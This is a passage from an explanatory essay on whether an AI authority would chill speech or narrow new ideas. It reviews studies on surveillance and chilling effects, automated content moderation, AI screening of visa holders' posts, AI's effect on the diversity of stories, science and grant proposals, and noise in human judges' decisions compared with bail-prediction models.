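Courts have long been wary of claims about chilling effects. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's monitoring of civilians because the plaintiffs had shown only a "subjective" chill and no specific harm. In 2013 it rejected similar fears about electronic surveillance as too speculative. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes the law professor Daniel Solove on why such claims are hard to judge. If courts take people's word that they were chilled, anyone can claim it, but hardly anyone could meet a requirement to prove what they would otherwise have said.

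Penney looked for evidence in what people read. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government list for monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. A sudden drop between the lines would suggest an immediate chilling effect, and a change in slope would suggest a lasting one.

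| Articles | Immediate fall in monthly views | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 853,586 (about 29%) | Still rising |
| 47, leaving out the article on Hamas | 540,318 (about 18%) | Falling |
| The 31 that raised the most privacy concerns | 262,075 (about 27%) | Falling |
| 25 comparison articles on security agencies | 1,099 (not statistically significant) | Rising slightly |

Penney chose the 31 most sensitive articles by having 415 internet users rate the topics, partly on how likely they would be to avoid each one if the government were watching. The comparison articles came from the same government list but covered subjects like the Department of Homeland Security, which few people would be afraid to look up.

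This is good evidence of an immediate effect. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, the drop was large, and the comparison articles barely changed. But the study covers a single event, and other news could have contributed. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent people to articles about terrorism, and some of the June drop may have been that interest fading. The leaks may also have drawn readers to articles about security agencies, which could have hidden a fall in the comparison group.

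The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker, because it depends on whether the article on Hamas is included. Views of that article rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With it included, the trend after June 2013 was still upwards, and without it the trend turned downwards. Leaving it out is reasonable, since interest in a war is little evidence about fear of surveillance, but the surges in views also show that curiosity about the news can overcome any such fear. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) notes that Wikipedia's combined counts of desktop and mobile views only go back to 2015. Penney's article counts covered only desktop readers, so part of a slow decline could come from people switching to phones, though this wouldn't explain a sudden drop.

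### Experiments on people who know they are being watched

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of the news. In 2016 the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reported an online experiment with 255 people, some of whom first read a reminder that the government monitors the internet. Among those who read it, people who thought surveillance was justified became less willing to voice opinions they believed were unpopular. This is a little surprising, since one might expect critics of surveillance to be the most nervous.

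In four experiments published in 2024, with about 1,200 participants, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by people. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while either an algorithm or a person monitored and evaluated them. Those monitored by the algorithm performed worse and complained more about the monitoring. In another, people resented an algorithm less if its purpose was to help them improve rather than to judge them. These experiments are the most direct evidence that being judged by a machine differs from being judged by a person. However, the tasks involved ordinary work, and participants didn't face consequences as serious as a fine or deportation.

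People also probably don't respond to surveillance in one fixed way. *Can Humans Detect AI* (2026), an experiment in which some writers learned that an AI detector would check their text, cites a systematic review of 19 studies that found no single "observer effect". The type of threat seems to matter a lot. According to *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, earlier research found that people censored themselves more when they faced personal legal threats or knew for certain about government surveillance than when a relevant law simply existed. People may also get used to being watched, so a half-hour experiment can't show how they would behave after ten years under an AI authority.

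### Automated content moderation

Private companies already run the largest systems that judge speech. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case about visa restrictions on people who study content moderation, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that public debate now happens largely on "a handful of internet platforms owned and operated by private entities". These companies use software to find posts that may break their rules or the law, and the software often removes those posts or shows them to fewer people without anyone reading them first. A platform can't imprison anybody, but people who lose an account can also lose their audience or their business.

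The best evidence of how often platforms restrict posts comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to tell users why they restricted a post and to send these explanations to a public database. In the database's first 100 days, in late 2023 and early 2024, eight large social media platforms sent about 353 million explanations, or 3.5 million a day. Many concerned spam and scams, which few people would miss.

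Users can also complain to the platform. In early 2026 the European Commission reported that users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. People are more likely to complain when they have a good case, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all removals. As with refused benefits, successful appeals are also weak evidence of how many mistakes nobody challenged. The Act also requires platforms to report error rates for their automated tools, but until recently each company chose its own method, so the older figures are hard to compare.

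Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. It announced at the same time that it would use automated removal less for minor violations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that Meta would then catch less of the harmful material.

Mistakes are also more common in some languages than in others. A 2022 review by the consultancy BSR, commissioned by Meta, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. At the time, Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Speakers of small languages may also have few people to appeal to. In its first report under the Digital Services Act, in 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators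 working in English, 81 in German, 52 in French and one in Polish. Newer language models handle far more languages, so the software may have improved, but someone still has to check how well it works in each one.

Platforms also have a financial reason to remove too much. Suppose that leaving up an illegal post costs a platform €99 on average, in fines and bad publicity, and wrongly removing a lawful one costs €1 in lost advertising. Removal is then cheaper whenever a post has more than a 1% chance of being illegal. If 100 posts each had a 2% chance, the platform would remove them all, although about 98 would be lawful. In general, if leaving up an illegal post costs *F* and removing a lawful one costs *c*, a platform that wants to minimise its costs removes any post whose probability of being illegal exceeds *c* / (*c* + *F*).

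A more accurate classifier would help by putting fewer posts in the doubtful range. It would not change the threshold, but the law can. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 threatened fines of up to €50 million and gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, which made *F* large. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but mainly for failures in how a platform runs its system, not for one missed post. It also raises *c* by making platforms explain removals and deal with complaints.

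None of these figures directly measures a chilling effect, because they count posts that people did publish. Users who have seen a harmless post disappear may avoid the whole subject or use code words. Others may move to another platform. Moving wouldn't help if a state ran the only system, or if every platform used the same classifier.

### Screening visa holders' posts in the United States

The American government has used AI to help find speech it objects to, and it can impose much harsher penalties than a platform. On 6 March 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to revoke the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas". Three unions with many members at universities sued that October: the United Auto Workers (UAW), the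 Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers.

United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the unions' account of how the screening works. Software searches social media for views the government dislikes, and analysts at the Department of Homeland Security write reports on some of the people it finds. State Department officials then decide whether to revoke a visa, after which immigration agents can arrest the person. The complaint cites a news report that officials use AI to help them check what tens of thousands of people on student visas have posted online. As the unions describe it, AI does the searching and people still make the decisions. This is well short of an AI authority, but the automated searching makes it possible to watch so many people.

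Separately, officers must check the social media of people who apply for certain visas. The State Department extended these checks to all applicants for student and exchange visas in June 2025, and to skilled workers on H-1B visas that December. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for green cards and work permits, said it had completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. That is far fewer than the 55 million visa holders whose posts the unions say the government's systems could process. But people can't see how often anyone checks, and officials have encouraged them to assume that the checks are constant. In April 2025 the agency posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its vetting "never stops". It said the aim was to identify risks to national security and public safety.

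The rules are also vague. The unions list official statements naming "hostile attitudes" towards American culture, or making light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, as grounds for action. In October 2025 the State Department announced that it had revoked six people's visas over comments about Kirk. In the formula above, the government raised *m*, *v* and *L* at once.

The unions surveyed their members about whether they had changed what they do online. The UAW is a party to the lawsuit, and its results cover the 770 respondents who already knew about the monitoring.

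| | Respondents | Changed their social media activity |
|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| Everyone else | 513 | 254 (50%) |
| Total | 770 | 471 (61%) |

Half of all 770 had refrained from posting at least once, and 122 had deleted an account. Most of those who changed their behaviour had cut back on criticism of the Trump administration, of Israel or of both. Some also gave up activities that seem unlikely to get anyone into trouble. One student stopped promoting fundraisers for groups like the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders, and other members declined to be named as co-authors of a union paper. The UAW also reports that some supporters did not vote in a union election because they feared surveillance.

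The United Auto Workers designed this survey to support a lawsuit, and members who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer it. If nobody outside the sample had changed their behaviour, the 471 who did would be about 0.4% of the union's roughly 120,000 members in higher education. The true share is probably well above that and well below 61%. The questions also described the programme in the unions' own terms. The survey can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the arrests, which frightened people who may never have heard of the software. Some members, especially citizens, said the policy had made them more active in the union. But many of the people surveyed had good reason to be afraid, so it's hard to dismiss all of their answers as exaggeration.

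### What the courts have decided

Judges have been more receptive to these claims than the Supreme Court was in 1972. Two academic associations sued, and after a nine-day trial Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that deporting people solely for supporting Palestinians or criticising Israel violated the Constitution (Associated Press, *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests*, 2025). In January 2026 he set the policy aside. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs, the appeals court has suspended the part of his order that would have let the associations' members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeal was still under way in late October 2026, when the government filed its brief (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026).

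In August 2026, Judge Noël Wise in California also ruled against deporting foreign students for their speech, in a case brought by Stanford's student newspaper and two visa holders. She wrote, "In the United States, freedom of speech belongs to the people" (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

Both rulings concern the punishment of speech, and neither settles whether the government may use AI to look for that speech. The unions' case raises that question more directly. According to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, the government argued that the unions lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, according to the Electronic Frontier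 Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. The unions still have to prove their allegations, because a court generally assumes at this stage that they are true.

At least one similar challenge has failed for lack of standing. In June 2025 an appeals court in Washington rejected a suit by two documentary film organisations against the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the organisations had not alleged that winning would repair their injuries. The case is another example of Solove's problem, that a policy that silences people can be hard to challenge because the plaintiffs have to show what they would have said and that a court order would make them willing to say it.

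### Could a machine make people freer to speak?

People also silence one another. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 27% of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online. A platform that removed nothing would still lose these posts, and nobody would count them. Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney, who also wrote the Wikipedia study, reported in 2019 that laws against online harassment might encourage women in particular to speak more. Both findings, like the unions' survey, rely on self-reports.

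An experiment by J. Nathan Matias, published in 2019, measured people's behavior on a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers. Across 2,190 discussions, the forum randomly chose which ones would show its rules at the top. The rules explained what moderators would remove. Where they appeared, newcomers were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow them, and about 70% more newcomers took part. Visible rules, enforced against abuse, can therefore lead to more speech. But these newcomers risked losing only a comment or an account, so the result doesn't show that visible rules would reassure somebody who could lose a visa.

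Predictability is the best argument for letting a machine judge speech. A student who must guess whether a particular official will dislike a comment has to allow for the harshest one. If one system applied a published rule consistently, the student could learn what the rule allowed and speak freely within it. The authority could even let people test drafts and promise not to punish anything the system approved, which would reduce *v* almost to zero for approved comments. But people would have to trust that promise, and they would be showing the authority the drafts they were most nervous about.

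A machine can remove uncertainty about what people may say only if someone can state the rule precisely. A ban on publishing a person's home address is fairly clear, but software can't apply a ban on "hostile attitudes" precisely until somebody chooses which attitudes count. Consistency can also make a bad rule worse. When human officials enforce a ban on criticising ministers, some criticism gets through because some officials are lazy and others privately agree with the critics. A machine that applied the ban perfectly would leave no doubt about what people may say, but it would block that criticism too.

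## Would an AI authority slow the arrival of new ideas?

An AI authority could hold back new ideas even if nobody were afraid to speak. It could change who produces ideas, because people who can ask a machine may stop coming up with their own. It could also choose which ideas get money and attention, as a research funder does, and decide what people may try, as a government does when it licenses a medicine or refuses a building permit. Nearly all the evidence is about who produces ideas and how, while the classic philosophical arguments are mostly about what people are allowed to try.

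### Why Mill and Hayek distrusted even a wise authority

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a government that silences an opinion assumes its own infallibility, because it denies everyone else the chance to judge that opinion. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered the wisest and most humane ruler of his time. Marcus Aurelius still persecuted the Christians, because he sincerely believed they would tear society apart.

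Mill accepted that every government has to act on its best judgement, and can do so without thinking itself infallible. But he said that we can trust a belief enough to act on it only because people have been free to attack it and have failed. A government that forbids such attacks destroys its reason for confidence. This would apply even to an AI authority with an excellent record, because the record is good evidence only as long as people can still try alternatives and show that the authority was wrong.

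Mill applied the argument to conduct as well as opinion. People differ, and nobody knows in advance which ways of life will turn out well, so he wanted room for "experiments of living" as long as they did not harm others. He also warned that if a government recruited all the ablest people in the country, nobody outside it would be competent to criticise it, and it would eventually sink into routine.

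The economist Friedrich Hayek made a different argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He said the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty ship about to sail, and only people on the spot have it. Prices let these people coordinate without pooling what they know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

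AI weakens part of this argument, since a government can now collect and process far more local detail than any planner could in 1945. But people can't put everything they know into words, and some facts don't exist until somebody acts. No database can show whether a street will support a kind of shop that nobody has opened before. Hayek later described competition as a way to discover such facts. His argument, like Mill's, implies that a central authority should tolerate some trials it expects to fail, though neither could say how many.

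### Does help from AI make people's work more alike?

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on variety. The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4, then a leading model, for either one short idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) than stories by people working alone. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

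But the stories with AI help also resembled one another more, so readers as a group got less variety even though each writer did better. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone.

The effect may depend on how one measures variety. A newer experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, found that stories in which AI did most of the creative work combined more genres than stories written without AI, 4.07 on average compared with 3.45. But writers who used AI drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime.

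Using several different models may not restore much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

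In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request will look alike on this scale even if they express different ideas. In their tests, 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. When the researchers repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and plenty of people would probably choose a river too. The researchers also got more varied answers by changing the prompt, so the similarity seems to be partly a default setting, though most users never change the defaults.

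### Has AI narrowed science?

AI seems to help scientists' careers while drawing them towards the same subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

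To measure breadth, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and calculated the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Engagement between papers that cited the same AI paper was also 22% lower, which suggests that many people were working around the same result without building on each other's work. The researchers found that AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, and that neither a topic's importance nor its funding explained the pattern.

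The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with other papers. Those that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, so the figure doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. If scientists use AI to write extra papers on data-rich subjects, the full range of science shrinks only if they abandon other subjects to do so. Most of the AI papers also used older kinds of AI, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. But the concentration seems real. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the five most popular topics' share of papers was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among the rest.

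Other studies suggest the opposite. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. Since AI papers attract more citations anyway, fashion may explain part of the difference.

The evidence from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is harder to dismiss. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation. If AI draws scientists to subjects that have data, an AI that supplies data about neglected subjects can widen the range of subjects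 they study.

AI can also propose research by itself. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas, each from five published papers. The ideas covered 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same areas, and stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields where the AI ideas were not narrower. Most of the models were small, but the one large commercial model, GPT-5.4, had a wider gap of about 11%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers in four areas of computing went on to do. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left the AI well short of the human range. But this test counts only ideas that people also had, so it would miss a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of.

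Developers can train models to be more adventurous. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model whose score for the range of its research approaches rose from 0.738 to 0.943 out of 1 after training that rewarded originality. More capable AI might also change what scientists choose to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a theory by the economist Joshua Gans, in which moderately capable AI encourages more work on well-understood subjects by making it easier, while highly capable AI leads scientists to more novel research.

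### Can AI have an idea that people missed?

Mathematics gives the clearest answer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture made by Paul Erdős in 1946 about how often points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant part of mathematics. The tools were familiar, and in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

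That description fits less well with a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, which settled the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are extremely hard to find. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

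People had missed some of these results because they were looking in the wrong direction. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that progress on Erdős's problem had probably suffered because mathematicians believed the conjecture was true. Quanta Magazine reports that AI also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mill warned about accepted beliefs going unchallenged, though in these cases the challenge came from AI. Even if AI's ideas are less varied than people's, they can increase the total variety when added to what people already think, but that variety is in danger if AI replaces the people.

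Choosing what to investigate next is also part of having ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts had the same agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with more than $9,000 for an expert's.

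The researchers supplied the problems, so *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can find a question worth asking. They had an AI model rate the originality of 540 final submissions by the models, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the published literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may have left little room for invention.

The models also had a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell to between 40% and 50% of its former level, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Mathematicians have an even better test, because a computer can check a finished proof. Governments rarely have a test like these. A computer can't prove that a new way of teaching children to read is better, and people may disagree about what "better" means.

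### Why scores based on past successes mark down the unfamiliar

Without such a test, somebody has to select ideas by judgement, and using an automated score for this can go wrong in a predictable way. The score is typically an estimate of a proposal's chance of success based on the results of similar past proposals. For example, a funder might have backed 1,000 projects that used a familiar method and ten that used a new one.

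| | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Past projects | 1,000 | 10 |
| Successes | 100 | 0 |
| Estimated success rate | 10% | 0% |
| Exploration bonus | 1.6 points | 15.8 points |
| Score with the bonus | 11.6 | 15.8 |

A funder that used only the estimated success rate would never fund the new method again. But even if the method really worked 15% of the time, there would be about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that the first ten projects all failed. The funder would then have given up on the better method and, without funding more of these projects, would never learn that it was better.

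An exploration bonus corrects for this by adding points to options with a short record. In this example, the bonus is 50/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of past projects of that kind, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. The bonus puts the new method ahead, so the funder tries the method again. If no project succeeded, the funder would drop the method after 19 failures. A method that worked 15% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of failing 19 times in a row.

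*Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman, tested a similar idea using a Fortune 500 company's data on job applicants. An algorithm that valued exploration chose candidates for interview who were more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's existing process, and it chose a more diverse group. A conventional algorithm that only learned from past applicants also improved the hiring rate, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. So an automated score does not have to penalize the unfamiliar. But somebody has to decide how much failure to accept, and an agency that has to defend its success rate will be tempted to accept very little.

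Human panels also mark down novelty. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. An AI that selected research would therefore replace a process that already has the bias against new ideas that critics fear from AI.

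It might also learn the fault from that process. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models agreed with experienced researchers on which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model shared the researchers' preferences, including any dislike of novelty.

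Applicants' use of AI may be making proposals more conventional before anyone judges them. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied grants from two American agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals whose wording showed more signs of AI were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among successful proposals, those with high AI use ranked lower for distinctiveness than those with low use, by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. The study compared proposals by the same scientist, and rewriting old summaries with AI barely changed their distinctiveness, so the difference is probably not just one of style.

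At the NIH, high AI use was also associated with a funding chance about four percentage points higher and about 5% more papers afterwards, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. Neither pattern appeared at the NSF. Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these differences, and scientists may use AI more for their safer projects. If AI is the cause, the NIH's human reviewers have been rewarding less distinctive proposals.

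As with employers, several independent funders limit the damage. With five funders, the chance that every one of them would see the better method fail ten times in a row is only about three in 10,000. An AI authority that distributed all public research money using a single score would lose this protection, even if the score was no worse than a typical panel's.

### When an authority learns from people it has influenced

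An AI authority could try to correct its standards by asking the public what it thinks. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could go wrong. In its mathematical model, an AI and a group of people all estimate the same quantity. The people make their own imperfect observations, but they also listen to the AI, which has learned from them. They mistake its answer for independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their added confidence and passes it back.

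Suppose there are *n* people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of *b*. Each time opinions pass from the people to the AI and back, the echoed confidence is multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everybody eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens once both weights are slightly above 0.1, so it can happen even if nobody trusts the AI very much.

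The evidence that this happens to real people is thin. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model and saw them converge on extreme views in all four debates they tried, but simulated people may not change their views as real people do. They also analysed records of 167,062 people using OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, variety fell after these changes on all six measures, but only two falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

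The theory also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge AI has gained from sources other than people. But it identifies a mistake that an AI authority could make even with free elections and regular surveys. If most people got their information from the authority, the authority might take their agreement as confirmation that it was right. To avoid this, it would need evidence that it had not influenced, such as results from places that had rejected its advice.

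### Who may try something new?

Such places exist only if somebody permits them. Permission matters most when nobody can judge an idea without trying it. A mathematician can publish a surprising proof without a licence, but somebody who wants to open a new kind of school needs premises, pupils and usually official approval, and may wait years for results.

A careful authority could prevent many discoveries while making very few mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each ask to try something new, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A person who succeeds gains 10 units of benefit, and a person who fails loses 1. The average attempt loses 0.78, so an authority that considers only the applicants' own interests will refuse them all. It will be right about 980 of them, but it will also prevent 20 successes. If 100 other people could have copied each success and gained as much, society would miss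 out on more than 20,000 units of benefit to avoid losing 980.

A better predictor could reduce this loss by picking out the 20 in advance. But as with refused loans, the authority never sees how the attempts it refuses would have turned out. It could learn from simulations, or from other countries if they allow what it forbids.

The calculation assumes that failures hurt only people who chose the risk, which was also Mill's condition, so it doesn't justify letting anyone sell an untested medicine or put up an unsafe building. An AI authority could also let people try more things than human officials do today, by deciding in a day on applications that now take a year, or by designing a small, safe trial where a nervous official would have refused.

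There is almost no direct evidence about which of these would happen, because the studies of stories, papers and grants mostly concern people who were free to ignore AI's suggestions. The worry about production is weak as long as people keep working alongside AI, because the measured narrowing is modest and AI has already found things that people missed. The worry about selection is stronger if a single score controls most of the money and nobody pays for exploration. The worry about permission is strongest, since a refusal stops even people who would have paid for the attempt themselves, but it rests almost entirely on reasoning. A government could begin to test it by letting a random share of refused low-risk projects go ahead and recording the results.

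## Are human officials any better?

Human officials perform poorly in some jobs. Identical cases can end very differently depending on who handles them, and some groups fare worse than others even where no software is involved. A machine could improve on that without being perfect. But comparing the two is difficult, because people disagree about what counts as an error and because the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm.

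### Different verdicts on the same case

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. It differs from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. If two widows are each owed €1,000 and one official pays €700 while another pays €1,300, the average payment is correct, but one widow is €300 short.

Statisticians often combine bias and noise in the average squared error, which equals *b*² + *s*², where *b* is the bias (the average error) and *s* is the noise (the standard deviation of the errors). The office with the two widows has a bias of 0 and noise of €300. An office that underpaid everybody by €300 would have a bias of €300 and no noise, and by this measure it would be equally inaccurate.

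People often don't realise how much their colleagues' judgements of the same case differ from their own. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. For two premiums averaging $10,000, that is the difference between $7,250 and $12,750.

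Judges also differ in how they decide similar cases. In a study published in 1974 by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 federal judges in and around New York gave hypothetical sentences to defendants from the same 20 files. In one extortion case, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years with no fine. Actual asylum decisions show similar gaps. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Courts mostly assigned cases without regard to their merits, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain much of that gap.

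Governments can reduce noise without using a machine. In 1984 the US Congress passed a law that led to binding guidelines for federal sentences. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated in 1999 that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9 under the guidelines. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and the legal scholar Crystal Yang later found that the differences between judges had doubled. Many judges had disliked the binding guidelines because they left too little room for unusual cases, which is also a common complaint about software.

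### Would a model have made better bail decisions?

The best-known evidence that a machine could outperform officials comes from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues, used records of arrests from 2008 to 2013. The records included about 758,000 defendants whom a judge had to jail or release before trial, and judges released almost three-quarters of them. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates. The model used the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

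Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56% missed court and 63% were arrested again. The researchers estimated that a model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates. Reports often describe the 24.7% figure as a fall in crime because the paper uses "crime" as shorthand for its main outcome, missed court dates. The researchers also found that a model could reduce rearrests, including for violent crime, and could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

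These figures are subject to the selective labels problem, since nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court. The simplest solution is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and then the assumption makes the model look better than it is.

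The researchers therefore also used differences in how strict the judges were. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The following invented numbers show how the test works.

| Per 100 defendants | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, with the model jailing 20 more | 70 | 7 |

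The model picks the 20 people it ranks as riskiest from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. Because all 90 went free, the researchers know which of them missed court. If 11 of the 20 did, jailing them would leave seven missed dates, compared with 12 for a strict judge who jailed just as many people. The model also did better on this test in the real data. But the test can't show what would happen if a model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed, so the predicted fall in jailing depends more heavily on the assumption about similar records.

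Some of the judges' errors seem to have been noise. When the researchers trained another model merely to imitate the judges, it outperformed them, probably because it copied their habits without their inconsistencies.

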